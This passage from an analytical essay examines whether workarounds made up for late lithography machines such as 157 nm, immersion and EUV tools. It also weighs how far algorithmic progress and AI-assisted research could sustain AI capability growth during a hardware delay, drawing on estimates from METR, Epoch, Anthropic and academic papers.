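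Others thought Intel was giving up too early. The German supplier Schott said it could deliver suitable lenses by 2007, and IBM and Texas Instruments still publicly backed the technology. But Silverman pointed out that each delay left fewer chip generations in which a new machine could earn back its cost. Investment in calcium fluoride wasn't coming either, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor industry ready to take 193-nanometer plunge*. A technology that is late enough may never arrive, because its customers have already adopted the workaround.

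Intel planned to extend 193 nm machines to the 65 nm node in 2005 and the 45 nm node in 2007. It credited its own mask makers with extending the machines to 65 nm. For 45 nm, its suppliers promised lenses with a numerical aperture of 0.93. At the lowest possible k1, such a lens prints dense patterns no finer than 0.25 × 193 / 0.93 = 52 nm, so there was hardly any room left. Silverman admitted that Intel would need every available optical technique and that the margin would be narrow.

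The better solution was immersion lithography, which fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with a thin layer of water. Light has a shorter wavelength in water, so 193 nm light shrinks to about 134 nm, which is shorter than the 157 nm light that had caused trouble. In the formula, this appears as a larger aperture. The lens in the example could then print 36 nm features instead of 52 nm ones.

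IEEE Spectrum's *lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* (2004) reports that an industry forum in Los Angeles chose immersion lithography over six other candidates in January 2004. Immersion's main attraction was how little factories would have to change. By August, engineers had data from full-field prototype machines and saw no obvious obstacle to production in 2007, according to *193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to Pass Industry Scrutiny, Symposium Finds* (2004). Immersion machines went on sale in 2005 and led the market within four years.

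The industry again underestimated optical lithography in its 2003 roadmap, which still placed the 32 nm node beyond the technology's reach (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2018). Chipmakers reached that node with 193 nm light and kept using it well past that point, because EUV machines were not used in mass production until 2019.

### Three ways to extend an old technology

Adner and Kapoor found that old machines improved for three reasons. One was a "last gasp" effort by a company that had invested heavily in them. When Nikon launched the first I-line machine in 1985, its rival Canon kept enlarging the lenses of its G-line machines and switched only when it could improve those machines no further.

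Research on a new technology can also improve the old one, an effect called "spillback". The work on calcium fluoride led to better lenses for 193 nm machines, even though the 157 nm machine it was meant for failed. Developing resists for shorter wavelengths likewise helped chemists improve those for longer ones.

The "last resort" was a joint decision by the industry to put more effort into the old technology because the new one would be late. This is how the 248 nm machines reached 130 nm. This response is the most relevant to a delay in AI hardware because the delay itself triggers it. It requires companies to see the delay coming and agree on what to do, which the chip industry could do through its roadmap and its research consortium, Sematech.

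Delays were common. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that the roadmaps usually put mainstream use of a new technology three to five years away. More often than not it took twice as long, and in many cases it never happened. Adner and Kapoor nevertheless find that chipmakers made steady progress along Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so a lithography machine's late arrival might not have been apparent from the finished chips.

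This is the strongest support for the workaround view, but it has two weaknesses. First, Moore's law was the industry's target, and companies shifted research effort to meet it. Their success shows that they could make up for a delay, but not how fast chips would have improved if the machines had arrived on time. Second, Moore's law describes only the number of transistors. Some other trends, such as rising clock speeds, did stop, and adding transistors doesn't make a chip proportionally faster if data reaches them too slowly.

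### How far the lithography record applies to AI

Adner and Kapoor acknowledge that studying a single industry limits their findings. Their ratings are also coarse, since a generation with five articles about its masks and resists counts the same as one with 20. Only one of the ten transitions falls in the coexistence regime. The four regimes fit every case, but with so few cases, a wrong theory could also have fit most of them.

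A more serious problem is that the study rates the old technology by what engineers later achieved with it. An analyst using the 1991 roadmap would have rated the 248 nm machine as having little room left to improve, since the industry expected it to stop at 250 nm. In hindsight, it had a lot of room. Adner and Kapoor reply that their experts all agreed on which generations had been near their limits, but those experts already knew how each generation had turned out. The regimes are therefore better at explaining past delays than at predicting whether a workaround will exist for the next one.

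Cause and effect also run both ways. The theory is that a new machine spreads slowly when the old one can still be improved, but in the last-resort cases, engineers improved the old machine because the new one was slow to arrive. The ratings are therefore a less convincing explanation of the waits, although these cases support the broader claim that the industry responds to delays.

Adner and Kapoor also warn that an industry may stagnate if complements are late and the old technology has no room left to improve. They found one such case in the late 1970s, when projection machines used mirrors that made it very hard to raise the aperture above 0.167, and their masks had to be as fine as the chip itself. Of the two rival technologies, electron-beam machines could take ten hours to write one wafer, and X-ray machines needed new masks and resists that didn't exist. The industry was lucky that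 the G-line machine went on sale in 1978. Its mask pattern was five or ten times the size of the circuit, which made masks much easier to produce, and its resist problems were manageable. Without that machine, chipmakers might have had to wait for years.

All ten transitions also differed from AI's situation in 2026 because the problem was how fine a pattern a machine could print, rather than a shortage of machines. A better mask makes every lithography machine in a factory more useful, but it doesn't produce more memory stacks or connect a data centre to the power grid. When there isn't enough of a part, a workaround has to reduce how much of it each AI chip needs, or find another supplier.

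### A forecast for AI hardware, graded four years later

In line with the workaround view, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac forecast in late 2021 that AI could still grow much further by adding compute, even though Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had declared Moore's law finished. Veedrac argued that transistors were still shrinking on trend, and that when this ended, chipmakers could stack chips and turn to new kinds of memory, while rich buyers could pay for much larger systems. Veedrac graded the forecast in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*.

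It did best on money and on interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. Spending rose enormously, and the industry met or exceeded the ambitious interconnect targets Veedrac had cited. AI chips improved so quickly that Veedrac could no longer tell how much of the gain came from smaller transistors. Part of it came from designing chips specifically for the arithmetic AI models use.

Memory has fared worse. Processors keep the data they use most often in SRAM, a fast memory made from the processor's own transistors. One version of the 3 nm process that TSMC introduced in 2023 has SRAM cells no smaller than those of its 5 nm process, and TSMC and Intel promise an improvement of just under 20% from the generation after that. Veedrac admits missing how important this limit would be.

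Veedrac was also too optimistic about replacements for DRAM, the main memory of most computers. Around 2021 there were many candidates, and Veedrac thought at least one was almost certain to succeed. Little has been heard of most of them since. DRAM itself did somewhat better than Veedrac expected, though its density still takes about a decade to double. Manufacturers now plan to build its cells in three dimensions. AI chip designers have mostly just used larger stacks of DRAM. Veedrac concludes that the most ordinary solution is usually the one that arrives, and that having ten possible solutions helps less than it seems to.

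In lithography, too, engineers got more out of existing machines with better masks, better resists and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, while electron beams, X-rays and 157 nm light all failed to displace those machines. So a long list of promising substitutes for a scarce part is weak evidence that one will be ready in time. It is more reassuring if engineers can still improve something that factories already use.

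Energy efficiency was harder to grade. With help from an AI model, Veedrac estimates that chips now do about 2.9 times as many operations per unit of energy on numbers of the same length. That would put the gain at about eightfold by 2028. A commenter had given a 65% chance of a tenfold gain, and Veedrac had been more pessimistic. The comparison understates what developers gained, because they now do more of their calculations with shorter numbers, which take less energy. Using shorter numbers is a workaround, but like k1 it has a lower limit, since a number needs at least one bit.

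In 2021 the chip industry's roadmap scheduled lines with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 8 nm for 2028, but it now schedules them for 2033. Part of the official explanation is that chipmakers have less need for finer lines, because they can save space by moving the power supply to the back of the chip and can join several chips in one package. Veedrac is unsure whether this means that shrinking has plateaued or that engineers keep finding easier gains.

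For AI, the distinction may matter less than which parts the easier gains require. A workaround for a shortage of one technology can make another scarce. Advanced packaging, for example, is one substitute for printing finer lines on chips, and AI chips already take up most of the world's supply of it.

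## The case that better algorithms carry progress through a hardware delay

When a chipmaking machine arrives late, the supply of chips stops growing, but the chips already in data centres keep running. Some people expect researchers to keep finding algorithms that get more out of those chips, even if packaging plants and power lines are delayed. They point out that better algorithms account for much of AI's recent progress, and that AI systems have begun to do some of the research. Critics reply that researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a hardware delay would slow that work too.

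### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute a model needs to reach a given capability. If developers can match last year's best model with a sixth of the compute, efficiency has risen sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a sixfold yearly gain as its central estimate.

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so models from different years have rarely taken the same tests. To compare them anyway, Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on one scale:

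score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

They then split capability into a part due to training compute, F, and a part due to algorithms, b:

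C = k × log(F) + b

The constant k is the gain in capability from more compute. It is hard to estimate from the whole history because compute and algorithms improved over the same years. Ho and colleagues instead compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's model families, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b, the part of capability that comes from algorithms, rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

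| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The result depends heavily on the choice of model family. A low k means that compute contributed little, so the method attributes more of the progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the estimate would be four- or fivefold.

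The rate at which capability would grow if training compute stayed fixed matters more for a hardware delay. Ho and colleagues estimate this rate at about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 when compute also grows. By their conversion, time horizons would double every seven or eight months instead of about every four, so progress would slow but come nowhere near stopping. However, the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the pace with growing compute. The calculation also assumes that algorithms would improve as fast as before without new chips.

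Other estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of threefold a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Two estimates for all of training are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Matching the pretraining performance of OpenAI's GPT-2 takes about 700 times less training now than it did in 2019, when the model came out, or roughly 2.5-fold less each year.

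### Anthropic's figures on training compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, the company's chief science officer writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could do that many operations in about four months. Outside estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

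Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Likewise, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The index scores come from different test set-ups, so small gaps mean little.

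Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering. This acceleration did not come from a new generation of lithography machines.

The low figure for Claude includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*. But the word "most" means there may be exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply there that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute.

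More importantly, the figure covers the training of released models but not the research behind them. In 2024, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs. If Anthropic divides its compute similarly, it uses about nine operations on other research for every one in a final run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So Anthropic's figures are good evidence that strong models no longer require record-breaking training runs, but they don't show that a laboratory could have discovered the same methods with fewer chips.

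McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

### The software feedback loop

A software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms used to build the next AI, could sustain progress without new chips. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks looking for signs of such a loop at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, staff numbers and compute.

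*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

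The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

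AI could also help a laboratory that is short of chips by choosing better experiments. Halving the compute needed per discovery would help as much as doubling the number of chips available for experiments. The gain may be smaller for experiments that have to be large, because even if good judgement leads to fewer failed tests, confirming a method at full scale still takes a test of the same size.

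### When the loop sustains itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree. Even fully automated research can slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. In their model, that requires

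(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research, for example, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, over a period when both rates are steady.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that AI passes the threshold if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Reported speed-ups among AI engineers since coding agents appeared imply a gain of about 9% per point. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising.

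Nine out of 15 gives the loop a strength of about 0.6. At that strength, an algorithmic improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. The loop therefore multiplies the progress from new chips and staff but cannot replace them.

In the earlier example of frozen compute, algorithms are improving 3.5-fold a year when all compute stops growing. Adding a feedback loop of constant strength changes the yearly gains as follows.

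| Strength of the loop | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 0.6 | 2.8-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1 | 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 1.2 | 4.2-fold | 7.7-fold | 33-fold |

With a loop strength of 0.6, time horizons would double about one and a half times in three years, compared with once if there were no loop. With a strength of 1, algorithms would improve as fast as ever, but time horizons would double only about two and a half times. That is half the 2019–2025 pace, because training compute would no longer add anything. The loop would have to be stronger than 1 to make up fully for the missing hardware.

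The strength is unlikely to stay constant, so the 33-fold gain is not a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, which could make growth speed up and then stall. Suppose a training run has two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original amount, and even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50%. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

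AI is likely to help most where results take little time and computing power to check, such as in making an existing model run faster. New model designs take more of both, because someone has to train a model to find out whether the design works.

### Why algorithmic research needs compute

A better AI research assistant produces more ideas, but the laboratory still needs chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues model this bottleneck. If capable AI and experimental compute are strong complements, capability has less effect on research as AI improves, and the strength of a once self-sustaining feedback loop can fall below 1, the level needed to sustain it. Shortages of human labour, data or compute for running AI researchers could have the same effect.

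How long better algorithms can sustain progress during a hardware delay depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, or how readily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources from 2014 to 2024 as the prices of labour and compute changed. Their baseline version counts all research compute equally and gives an elasticity of about 2.6, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. Their other version counts compute by the number of experiments it allows near the size of the leading models. It gives an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra labour could barely make up for a lack of compute.

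The versions differ so much because the price of each operation fell, while experiments near the frontier became more expensive as leading models grew. If the elasticity were 2.6, AI researchers could make up for almost any shortage of chips, but if it were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued against the more pessimistic reading in 2025. As training runs grew, laboratories could run fewer full-size experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow, so researchers must have learned much from small ones. Davidson also expects more capable AI to learn more from each experiment. But for AI systems to keep making progress for years on a fixed stock of chips, small experiments must continue to predict how increasingly advanced models behave.

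The elasticity also affects how to read METR's findings. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This model has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress becomes twice as fast. If compute stays fixed, progress becomes only about 1.5 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this lowers AI's own share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to below 50%.

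METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle Tadepalli's point, because compute for experiments could have grown faster even if training runs kept growing at the same rate. If Tadepalli is right, a chip shortage would have removed much of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI.

### How much compute past discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute it took to develop 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

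About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if each project had been limited to the number of operations it took to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100 chips. The original experiments on the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, ran on a single machine with eight older chips. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to test them. They could still need a lot of hardware, however. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, briefly took a system as fast as about 50 H100s.

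Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This supports the view that better algorithms could make up for a hardware delay, because laboratories would still each have far more than the eight chips allowed by one limit Barnett considers.

However, algorithmic innovations are taking more compute to develop. Among those that took a significant amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 operations. A laboratory whose compute stayed fixed could run less than half as many such projects each year as the year before. World computing capacity has lately grown about as fast as these requirements, so new chips have roughly kept up. Researchers may need less compute than the trend suggests, since those with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether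 or not they have to, and Barnett expects them to use compute more sparingly in a shortage.

The totals probably understate the resources the discoveries required. They cover the published experiments but leave out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method holds up in large models. They also exclude innovations that companies have kept secret, as well as reinforcement learning, which was behind many of the recent gains. Barnett's count shows that many good ideas began with small experiments, but it is less informative about the resources needed to sort them from the ideas that failed.

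### The effect of a tenfold cut

A laboratory with less compute can run fewer experiments and has less training in which to apply the results. An estimate from July 2026 combines both effects using the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI speeds up AI research. It compares two companies at the same level of capability. One keeps its current compute, the other loses 90% of it, and neither adds more. The second company takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times as long.

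The cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. In the simulation, a better algorithm makes future training more productive but does nothing for training that has already taken place. Progress therefore slows tenfold at first. It then partly recovers, because algorithms keep improving and each remaining operation achieves more. Once it has settled, the slowdown N is

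N = (p × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

Here p is the factor by which research effort falls, and β, as before, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. N approaches 10 when β is very large, where better algorithms can't make up for the lost training, and approaches p as β nears zero. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 for compute, a tenfold cut reduces research effort by a factor of 2.8. If β is 1, N is the square root of 28, or about 5.3.

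The simulation treats AI progress as one continuous training run, which favours the company with less compute. Real laboratories sometimes have to start a model from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the chips. On the other hand, the simulated company can't move compute from final training to experiments when that would help, though a real one could. The timing of the cut makes only a modest difference. If the cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding, the median slowdown is about five.

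If a laboratory planned to expand its compute 2.6-fold a year but added none because lithography machines arrived late, it would have about a tenth of the planned amount after two and a half years, even though it had lost no chips. The estimate suggests that progress would by then be several times slower than planned but would not stop. After a six-month delay, the laboratory would have about 60% of the planned amount, and better algorithms could make up a much larger share of that smaller gap.

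### Algorithms and compute grew together

The estimates of algorithmic progress, including the sixfold yearly gain, all come from years in which laboratories were adding compute. Nobody has observed a leading laboratory working for several years with a fixed number of chips. Ho and colleagues compared models within a family, which separates the effect of training compute on a model from the effect of its algorithms, but doesn't show how many of those algorithms researchers would have found with fewer experiments.

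Some of the measured gain may also depend on the size of the models. Ho and colleagues assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they lack the data to test this. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the yearly gain in pretraining was 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates would compound to nearly eightfold for a small model and almost a hundredfold for a frontier one.

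If algorithms save more compute in larger models, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is a benefit of scaling up. A hardware delay would hold training runs at their present size, so developers would lose that part even if researchers had as many good ideas as before. Small experiments would also be less reliable, since a method that looks unimpressive in a small model might be valuable in a large one. This would weaken Barnett's evidence that experiments using little compute are often sufficient.

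Laboratories have records that could narrow the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. During its assessment, METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic did not allow METR to publish them.

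## Whether the late arrival of EUV lithography slowed computing

Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, once expected chipmakers to be using the machines for volume production by 2006. The first product with EUV-printed chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019 (Hofman 2022, *Making EUV*). Chipmakers had to keep using the older 193 nm light for those 13 years, so the delay is a good test of whether workarounds can make up for a late machine.

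### A date that kept moving

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first EUV images in 1986, to an audience that seemed unwilling to believe them. That year, AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed similar research to the US government. VerWey writes that the reviewers were scathing and thought chips would never need features as small as 100 nm. Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, nevertheless approved $200 million for EUV in 1992. When the Department of Energy stopped funding EUV work at its laboratories a few years later, Intel and its partners committed $250 million to continue it.

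By then the industry's roadmap called for a new kind of lithography by 2005, though nobody knew which kind. In 1997 a Sematech task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates. Early production dates for EUV appeared in Computable, a Dutch trade paper, and in SpaceDaily. Later dates appear in Fudzilla's *Intel about to miss the boat on EUV* and in *ITRS lithography roadmap*, a review by two Sematech engineers, Neisser and Wurm (2015).

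| Forecast made | Forecaster | Production expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | US EUV consortium | 2007 |
| 2001 | US EUV consortium | 2005–2006 |
| 2003 | Intel | 2009 |
| Mid-2000s | ASML, Nikon and Canon | 2009 (machines ready) |
| 2011 | Neisser and Wurm | 2014 |
| About 2011 | Intel | late 2015 |
| 2015 | Neisser and Wurm | 2018 |

After 1997, every forecaster put EUV production three to six years away, but in 2001 it was actually 18 years away. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* reports that the planned chip generation also changed, from 45 nm to 28 nm and then to 16 or 14 nm. Production finally began at 7 nm. Pessimists were wrong too, including a conference speaker who predicted in 2005 that nobody would ever make a profit printing wafers with EUV.

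The 2015 forecast was wrong by only about a year. By then, engineers could measure most of the remaining problem in watts and wafers per hour. The forecasters of 2001 had only one prototype and a list of things nobody had yet built.

### Too little light

ASML shipped its first two EUV prototypes in 2006. A prototype took more than 21 hours to expose one wafer. Neisser and Wurm cite a 2014 estimate that EUV would have to expose 75 wafers an hour to be cheaper than the alternative at the 7 nm node.

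The main problem was the light source. One laser pulse spreads each droplet of tin into a wider target, and a second, stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) describes some of the difficulties in raising the power. Each exploding droplet disturbs the ones behind it, so the droplets have to travel faster and further apart. Tin also lands on the mirror that collects the light, so ASML blows hydrogen through the chamber to slow the debris and carry the tin away.

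If the time spent moving wafers is small, output depends on two numbers:

wafers per hour = constant × source power / dose

ASML planned to reach 75 wafers an hour with a 125-watt source and a resist that needed a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre. In 2015 the source gave 80 watts, and the best resists needed about 40 millijoules. That works out at 75 × (80/125) × (20/40), or 24 wafers an hour. The machines were also running only 51% of the time.

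EUV light sources produced about 25 watts in 2012. In 2017, ASML demonstrated a 250-watt source, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour, about 2,600 times as fast as the prototype. Chipmakers began spending heavily on EUV factories the next year. EUV machines exposed more wafers between January 2018 and late 2019 than in the previous seven years.

### Masks, resists and protective films

The largest cause of the delay was the light source, which is part of the machine rather than a complement to it. The complements were masks, resists, protective films, mask-inspection tools and chip-design software. Several of these were also late, but better versions would not have made a 25-watt source economical.

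An EUV mask reflects light instead of letting it through, and a defect under its surface can print on every chip. Sematech spent ten years learning to make blank masks with no serious defect larger than 50 nm, and succeeded in 2014. Chipmakers also wanted a pellicle, a thin film that keeps dust off the mask. Light crosses the film twice, on its way to the mask and back, so ASML's 2018 film, which let through 83% of the light on each pass, delivered only 69% overall. Neisser and Wurm had expected chipmakers to start production without a pellicle.

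A resist that needs half the dose raises output as much as a source with twice the power, so chemists could in principle have made up for the weak source. But resists that left smoother lines needed a higher dose. In test results that Fomenkov reports, the leading resist of 2017 needed 21 millijoules and left lines with a roughness of 5.5 nm, while the leading resist of 2019 cut the roughness to 3.5 nm but needed 37 millijoules. ASML quoted its machines' speeds at a dose of 20 millijoules, so a chipmaker that wanted smoother lines got fewer wafers an hour than advertised.

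Engineers had also expected the mirrors to be the hardest problem, Hofman writes, but the German company Zeiss solved it early. Anyone trying to predict which component will delay AI hardware in 2030 could misjudge it in the same way.

Some of EUV's delay came from a lack of money and urgency. VerWey notes that engineers' success in extending the older machines made EUV less urgent in the early 2000s. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML, mostly in exchange for shares, and the power of the EUV light source rose tenfold over the next five years. Although some of that progress was already under way, earlier money might have brought the machines sooner. If so, extending the older machines helped chipmakers cope with EUV's delay but also lengthened it.

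### Printing one layer several times

Chipmakers worked around the delay with multiple patterning. One exposure on a 193 nm immersion machine can print lines about 80 nm apart. To print them closer together, a chipmaker can print every second line, etch the pattern into the wafer, and then print the remaining lines in the gaps. The two patterns have to line up to within a few nanometres.

Another method avoids the second alignment. The chipmaker prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin layer of another material, and removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain where each line was, so there are now twice as many lines, 40 nm apart. Repeating the procedure gives four times the original number, 20 nm apart.

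Multiple patterning takes k1 in the resolution formula below 0.25, the limit for a single exposure. Semiconductor Digest's *ITRS 2010* (2011) reports that the roadmap's 2010 update included a k1 of 0.15 for 22 nm lines, and describes such methods as backup plans forced by the delay of EUV. Chipmakers made the 22 nm and 14 nm generations with multiple patterning and planned to use quadruple patterning at 10 nm. VerWey concludes that, contrary to the roadmap's prediction, the delay did not end Moore's law, mainly because engineers had extended the older lithography.

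Making 7 nm chips without EUV was expensive. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 without it. ASML sells EUV machines and has reason to choose a flattering example, but even half that difference would be large. Every additional step uses more materials and factory time, and adds another chance of a defect that ruins the chip. If each step left 99.5% of chips intact, nine steps would leave 96% and 34 steps would leave 84%.

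Designers also lost some freedom. The side-wall method produces parallel lines, which the chipmaker must cut into useful shapes with further exposures. EUV can print more complicated two-dimensional patterns directly. Neisser and Wurm therefore thought chipmakers would still switch to EUV, even though quadruple patterning could already print lines as fine as they would need until about 2020.

### Whether chips slowed

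Intel's published figures for transistor density show a slowdown after 2014.

| Intel process | Production began | Million transistors per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 2007 | 3.3 |
| 32 nm | 2009 | 7.5 |
| 22 nm | 2011 | 15.3 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 37.5 |
| 10 nm | 2019 (in volume) | 100.8 |

Intel's transistor density doubled every two years from 2007 to 2014, but the doubling time rose to three and a half years between 2014 and 2019. At the earlier pace, Intel would have reached its 10 nm density around 2017, about two years earlier than it did.

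The lack of EUV machines was part of the reason Intel had trouble with its 10 nm chips. Intel decided by 2015 to make them without EUV, and some layers then needed four or more patterning steps. Intel's management later blamed these steps for the large number of faulty chips. But Intel had also tried to raise density 2.7-fold in a single generation and switched to cobalt for some of the finest wires. Any of these three could have caused trouble by itself.

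TSMC had no EUV machines in production either, but it did not slow down. It made Apple's A8 phone processor in 2014, with 2 billion transistors on 89 square millimetres, and the A12 in 2018, with 6.9 billion on 83. Transistor density therefore doubled about every 2.1 years. Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* (2026) attributes Intel's decline to its decision to stay with older machines while TSMC moved to EUV. That explanation fits the years after 2019 better than the years before, because TSMC had caught up with Intel by 2018 without EUV. Intel's next process used EUV and was also late.

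Density didn't grow faster when EUV arrived, either. Apple's A14 of 2020, which TSMC made with EUV, had 11.8 billion transistors on 88 square millimetres. From the A12 to the A14, density grew at a rate that would double it in 2.9 years. Part of each chip is memory, which shrank less than the rest, and finer printing could not fix that.

The effect on cost is harder to judge. As EUV machines began to ship in volume, Semiconductor Engineering wrote that even with EUV, the price per transistor was no longer falling as fast as it had before double patterning and finFETs (transistors with a raised fin). Those two changes arrived at nearly the same time, so the price trend can't separate their effects. Multiple patterning must have added to the cost because it requires extra steps, but if it had been the main cause of the slower price decline, EUV would probably have restored most of the old rate.

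For AI the delay mattered even less. Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2020 to 2022, the A100, was made on a TSMC 7 nm process that did not use EUV. Nvidia's first large AI chip made with EUV was the H100, in 2022. The chips used for deep learning during its rise, up to and including the first large language models, were printed with deep ultraviolet light.

On this evidence, EUV's delay raised costs and contributed to two lost years at Intel, but did not cause a plateau in computing. Chips might have improved faster if EUV had arrived in 2006, and density figures cannot rule that out. Still, the evidence supports the workaround view much more strongly than the view that a late machine holds everything up.

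### Chinese chipmakers without EUV

China is a harder test because its chipmakers have to work without EUV while their competitors use it. The Netherlands has blocked ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 the restrictions expanded to some of the better deep ultraviolet machines. According to 박 and 황 (2026), in *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'*, Chinese companies still make advanced chips by exposing each layer several times, which takes longer, costs more and makes it harder to raise yields. Most of their machines still come from ASML. As of September 2026, the chipmaker SMIC and the electronics company Huawei were only testing China's own advanced deep ultraviolet machines.

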